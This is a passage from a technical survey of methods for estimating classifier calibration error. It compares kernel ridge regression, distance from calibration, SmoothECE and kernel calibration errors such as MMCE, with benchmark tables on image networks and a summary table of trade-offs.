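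$$q(u) = D\,(A+\lambda n I)^{-1}a(u), \qquad \text{estimated squared gap at } u = \lVert q(u)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The kernel is a Gaussian with a fixed width. A second version of the estimator fits the product of two examples' residuals directly, as a function of both predictions.

A very wide Dirichlet kernel pulls $\hat R$ towards the overall class frequencies, whereas a very large penalty $\lambda$ in kernel ridge regression shrinks $q$ towards zero, which makes every model look calibrated. This shrinkage may explain why kernel ridge regression beat Risk Alignment on synthetic data with 16 and 32 classes, where the true squared error was close to zero. Kernel ridge regression is still a plug-in estimator, so noise in $q$ raises the estimate while the penalty lowers it.

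The value of $\lambda$ is chosen using the criterion described earlier, which measures how well each candidate predicts the products of held-out residuals. The average squared difference between the predictions and these products is called the "calibration estimation risk". In a simulation with five classes and 500 examples, where the true $R$ was known, the average risk was lowest at the correct solution.

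The main drawback is computing time. Solving for $q$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, compared with $n^2$ for the kernel average. With 10,000 examples, that is a trillion operations instead of 100 million. The version for pairs would take $n^6$ if programmed naively, but a matrix decomposition reduces this to $n^3$. The method is also limited to squared errors.

Gruber and Bach compared the estimators on image networks. They used 80% of each test set for tuning and the rest for the final estimate. The table shows the square root of the risk, multiplied by 100, for top-label calibration on CIFAR-10. Even a perfect estimator would have a positive risk, because the labels are random.

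| Network | 15 bins | Beta kernel | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 14.96 | 14.98 | 14.96 |
| DenseNet-40 | 6.14 | 13.70 | 6.11 |
| Wide-ResNet-32 | 5.03 | 12.31 | 5.03 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.40 | 7.46 | 5.38 |
| ResNet-110 SD | 4.73 | 10.65 | 4.72 |

The Beta kernel did much worse for four of the five networks. Choosing the bandwidth by likelihood cannot be the cause, because this test chose it by the risk itself. Gruber and Bach do not explain the difference. For DenseNet-40, the difference is as large as it would be if the kernel estimate of the gap were 1 for about an eighth of the predictions, which suggests a numerical problem with very confident predictions. The official code also returned undefined values for a small share of predictions, which Gruber and Bach removed.

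For canonical calibration on CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet kernel had a lower risk than kernel ridge regression for three networks and a higher one for two, with differences of about 1% or less. No estimator was best overall, and Gruber and Bach acknowledge that the risk may not be sensitive enough to rank them.

### Distance from calibration

The remaining methods do not estimate the average distance between $R$ and the prediction. Their starting point is that this distance can jump when predictions barely change. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, ask instead how far the predictions would have to move for the classifier to be calibrated. For two classes, with $f$ and $g$ now standing for the probability of class 1, they define the distance from calibration as

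$$\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert .$$

Here $g$ may be any calibrated classifier of the inputs, not just a function of $f(x)$. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, the $L_1$ error is 0.49. But moving every prediction to 0.50 gives a calibrated classifier, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.01.

This distance changes continuously with the predictions. If the predictions change by 0.001 on average, the distance to any fixed classifier $g$ changes by at most 0.001, and so does the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier. The distance to the nearest calibrated classifier is also never larger than the $L_1$ error, because replacing each prediction with its $R$ gives a calibrated classifier, and the average size of that change is the $L_1$ error.

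The distance depends on the inputs, which is a practical flaw. Two classifiers can have the same predictions and labels but different distances from calibration, because the inputs determine which groups another classifier could separate. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based only on predictions and labels can approximate the distance more closely than a quadratic relationship allows. Ignoring constant factors, such a measure may not distinguish a distance of 0.01 from one of 0.1.

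They call a measure "consistent" if powers of the distance bound it from above and below. This is unrelated to statistical consistency, which Popordanoska and colleagues proved for their estimator. The $L_1$ error is not consistent in the new sense, because it can be near 0.5 when the distance is almost zero. Ordinary binning is not consistent either, but it becomes so if one chooses the bin width at random, shifts all the edges by a random amount and adds the average bin width to the result.

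### Smoothing the residuals

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, propose a consistent measure based on kernel smoothing. SmoothECE averages the residuals $y_i-f_i$ of nearby examples, whereas the Dirichlet-kernel estimator averages their labels and subtracts the prediction in the middle. For a kernel $k_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, the smoothed error is

$$s(\sigma)=\int_0^1\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k_\sigma(t,f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\Big|\,dt .$$

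Comparing each label with its own prediction, as in *T-Cal*, removes the smoothing bias for calibrated models, so with unlimited data $s(\sigma)$ is zero for these models at any kernel width $\sigma$. The kernel is a Gaussian whose weight outside $[0, 1]$ is reflected back into that interval.

SmoothECE is the error $s(\sigma)$ at the one width $\sigma$ where $s(\sigma)=\sigma$, so the user does not choose the width. Only one such width exists because $s(\sigma)$ never increases as $\sigma$ grows. A program finds it by trying a width, increasing it if the error is larger than the width, and decreasing it otherwise.

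The reason for this rule is that smoothing blurs each prediction by about $\sigma$. A much larger width than the error would hide the miscalibration, and a very small one would bring back the jumps of the $L_1$ error. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove two bounds for a fixed width. At the chosen width, where both $\sigma$ and the reported value equal $s$, they imply that:

- random changes to the predictions that average at most $2s$ would make the classifier calibrated;
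- no calibrated classifier is closer than $s^2/(1+s)$.

If a classifier has a SmoothECE of 0.05, the smallest average change to its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated is between 0.0024 and 0.10.

With unlimited data, SmoothECE is never larger than the $L_1$ error, but in a finite sample label noise can push it higher. When Berta and colleagues used it to estimate the two-class $L_1$ error, it was too high in 87% of the tests, and its total error was 37% on the scale used above. It still ranked models well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true $L_1$ errors, compared with 0.66 for standard V-ECE and 0.59 for the plug-in kernel.

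SmoothECE handles two-class problems, and multi-class problems once they are reduced to two classes, as in top-label calibration. TorchUncertainty's *SmoothCalibrationError* uses the top label and by default smooths on the log-odds scale, which makes the kernel narrower for probabilities near 1. Its values may therefore differ from those of the original code, which uses the reflected kernel.

### Testing residuals against a family of functions

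MMCE, which served as a rival training penalty in the 2022 experiments, never estimates $R$ at all. It belongs to a group of measures that look for a function $w$ of the prediction that correlates with the residuals:

$$\sup_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\langle w(f(x)),\, y-f(x)\rangle\big] .$$

For a calibrated classifier, this is zero whatever functions are allowed, because the residuals average to zero at every prediction. If $w$ can be any function with entries between −1 and 1, the best choice is the sign of $R-f(x)$ for each class, which gives the $L_1$ error. The $L_1$ error jumps because such a $w$ can switch from −1 to 1 between two almost identical predictions. Restricting $w$ to functions that change gradually prevents this.

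The smooth calibration error allows functions between −1 and 1 whose slope is at most 1. MMCE and other kernel calibration errors allow the functions that a chosen kernel can build, up to a fixed size. The best function then has a closed form, and the square of the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(f,f')\,\langle y-f,\; y'-f'\rangle\big],$$

where $(f,y)$ and $(f',y')$ are the predictions and labels of two independent examples and $\kappa$ is the kernel. One estimates it by averaging over all pairs of different examples, which takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. This average is right in expectation for any sample size and any number of classes. Its random error is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$, because it is an average of bounded products.

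Here the kernel is part of the definition of the quantity being measured, not a tool for estimating it, so changing the kernel's width changes the quantity, and values from different kernels are not comparable. The kernel's shape also matters. With two classes, Błasiok and colleagues show that the Laplace kernel $e^{-|f-f'|}$ gives a consistent measure but the Gaussian kernel does not. SmoothECE can use a Gaussian because it adjusts the width to the size of the error.

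The next table shows the value each measure would take with unlimited data, both for the earlier model, which predicts 0.49 and 0.51, and for a version whose predictions are closer to 0.5.

| Measure | Predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 | Predictions one millionth from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ error, counting the gap once | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.01 | at most 0.000001 |
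| SmoothECE | 0.062 | 0.0006 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0049 | 0.0000005 |
| Laplace kernel calibration error | 0.049 | 0.0005 |

Every measure except the $L_1$ error approaches zero as the predictions approach 0.5. But their values differ by a factor of more than ten in the middle column, so none of them can be read as an average gap between predicted and true probabilities.

Kernels can also compare inputs instead of predictions. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, require each prediction to match the class frequencies among examples with similar features. This is stricter than calibration. In the earlier medical example, a calibrated model gives a risk of 0.6 to two groups with true risks of 1 and 0.2. If the groups have different features, the model's local calibration error is 0.4 in each group. The result depends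 on the measure of similarity between inputs, which for images usually compares a network's internal features.

### Average gap or stable measure

The $L_p$ error is easier to interpret than a squared or Kullback-Leibler error. A canonical $L_1$ error of 0.06 means that the entries of the probability vector are off by a total of 0.06 on average. But a developer can use a squared or Kullback-Leibler error to decide whether recalibration is worthwhile.

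The stable measures can be small even when recalibration would substantially improve the predictions. For the model with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, recalibration would reduce the Brier score, computed for class 1 only, from 0.24 to zero. The $L_1$ error of 0.49 reflects this room for improvement, but the distance from calibration is at most 0.01.

Błasiok and colleagues argue that the $L_1$ error is likely to overstate the distance from calibration of neural networks, because a network may give a different prediction for every input. No finite sample can show how $R$ varies between almost identical predictions, so a measure that does not depend on such variation is easier to estimate. In experiments by Chidambaram and colleagues on image networks, binned and smoothed errors nearly agreed for top-label calibration, which suggests that the choice of measure often matters little in that setting.

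Fewer estimators are available for canonical calibration. SmoothECE and the theory of distance from calibration cover only two classes, and Gruber and Bach describe the multiclass kernel calibration errors as hard to interpret. The remaining options for estimating an average gap for whole probability vectors are the Dirichlet kernel, V-ECE and, for squared error, kernel ridge regression. On current evidence, V-ECE is the most accurate of these for tabular data, but there is no comparable test on image networks.

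| Method | Target | Direction of error | Cost for $n$ examples | Classes | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet kernel, plug-in | $L_p$, squared or Kullback-Leibler error | Either; nearly always too high in the benchmark | $n^2$ | Any, but unreliable with many | Bandwidth and kernel placement |
| V-ECE | The same errors and other convex distances | Too low on average, unless the true error is near zero | Fitting 40 boosted-tree models | Any; tested up to 26 | Recalibration map and number of folds |
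| Kernel ridge regression | Squared error | Either | $n^3$ | Any | Penalty and kernel width |
| SmoothECE | Smoothed two-class error | At most the $L_1$ error with unlimited data; noise raises it | About $n$, using a grid | Two, or top label | None |
| Kernel calibration errors, including MMCE | Correlation of residuals with a family of functions | None on average for the squared value, using different examples in each pair | $n^2$ | Any | Kernel and width, which define the target |
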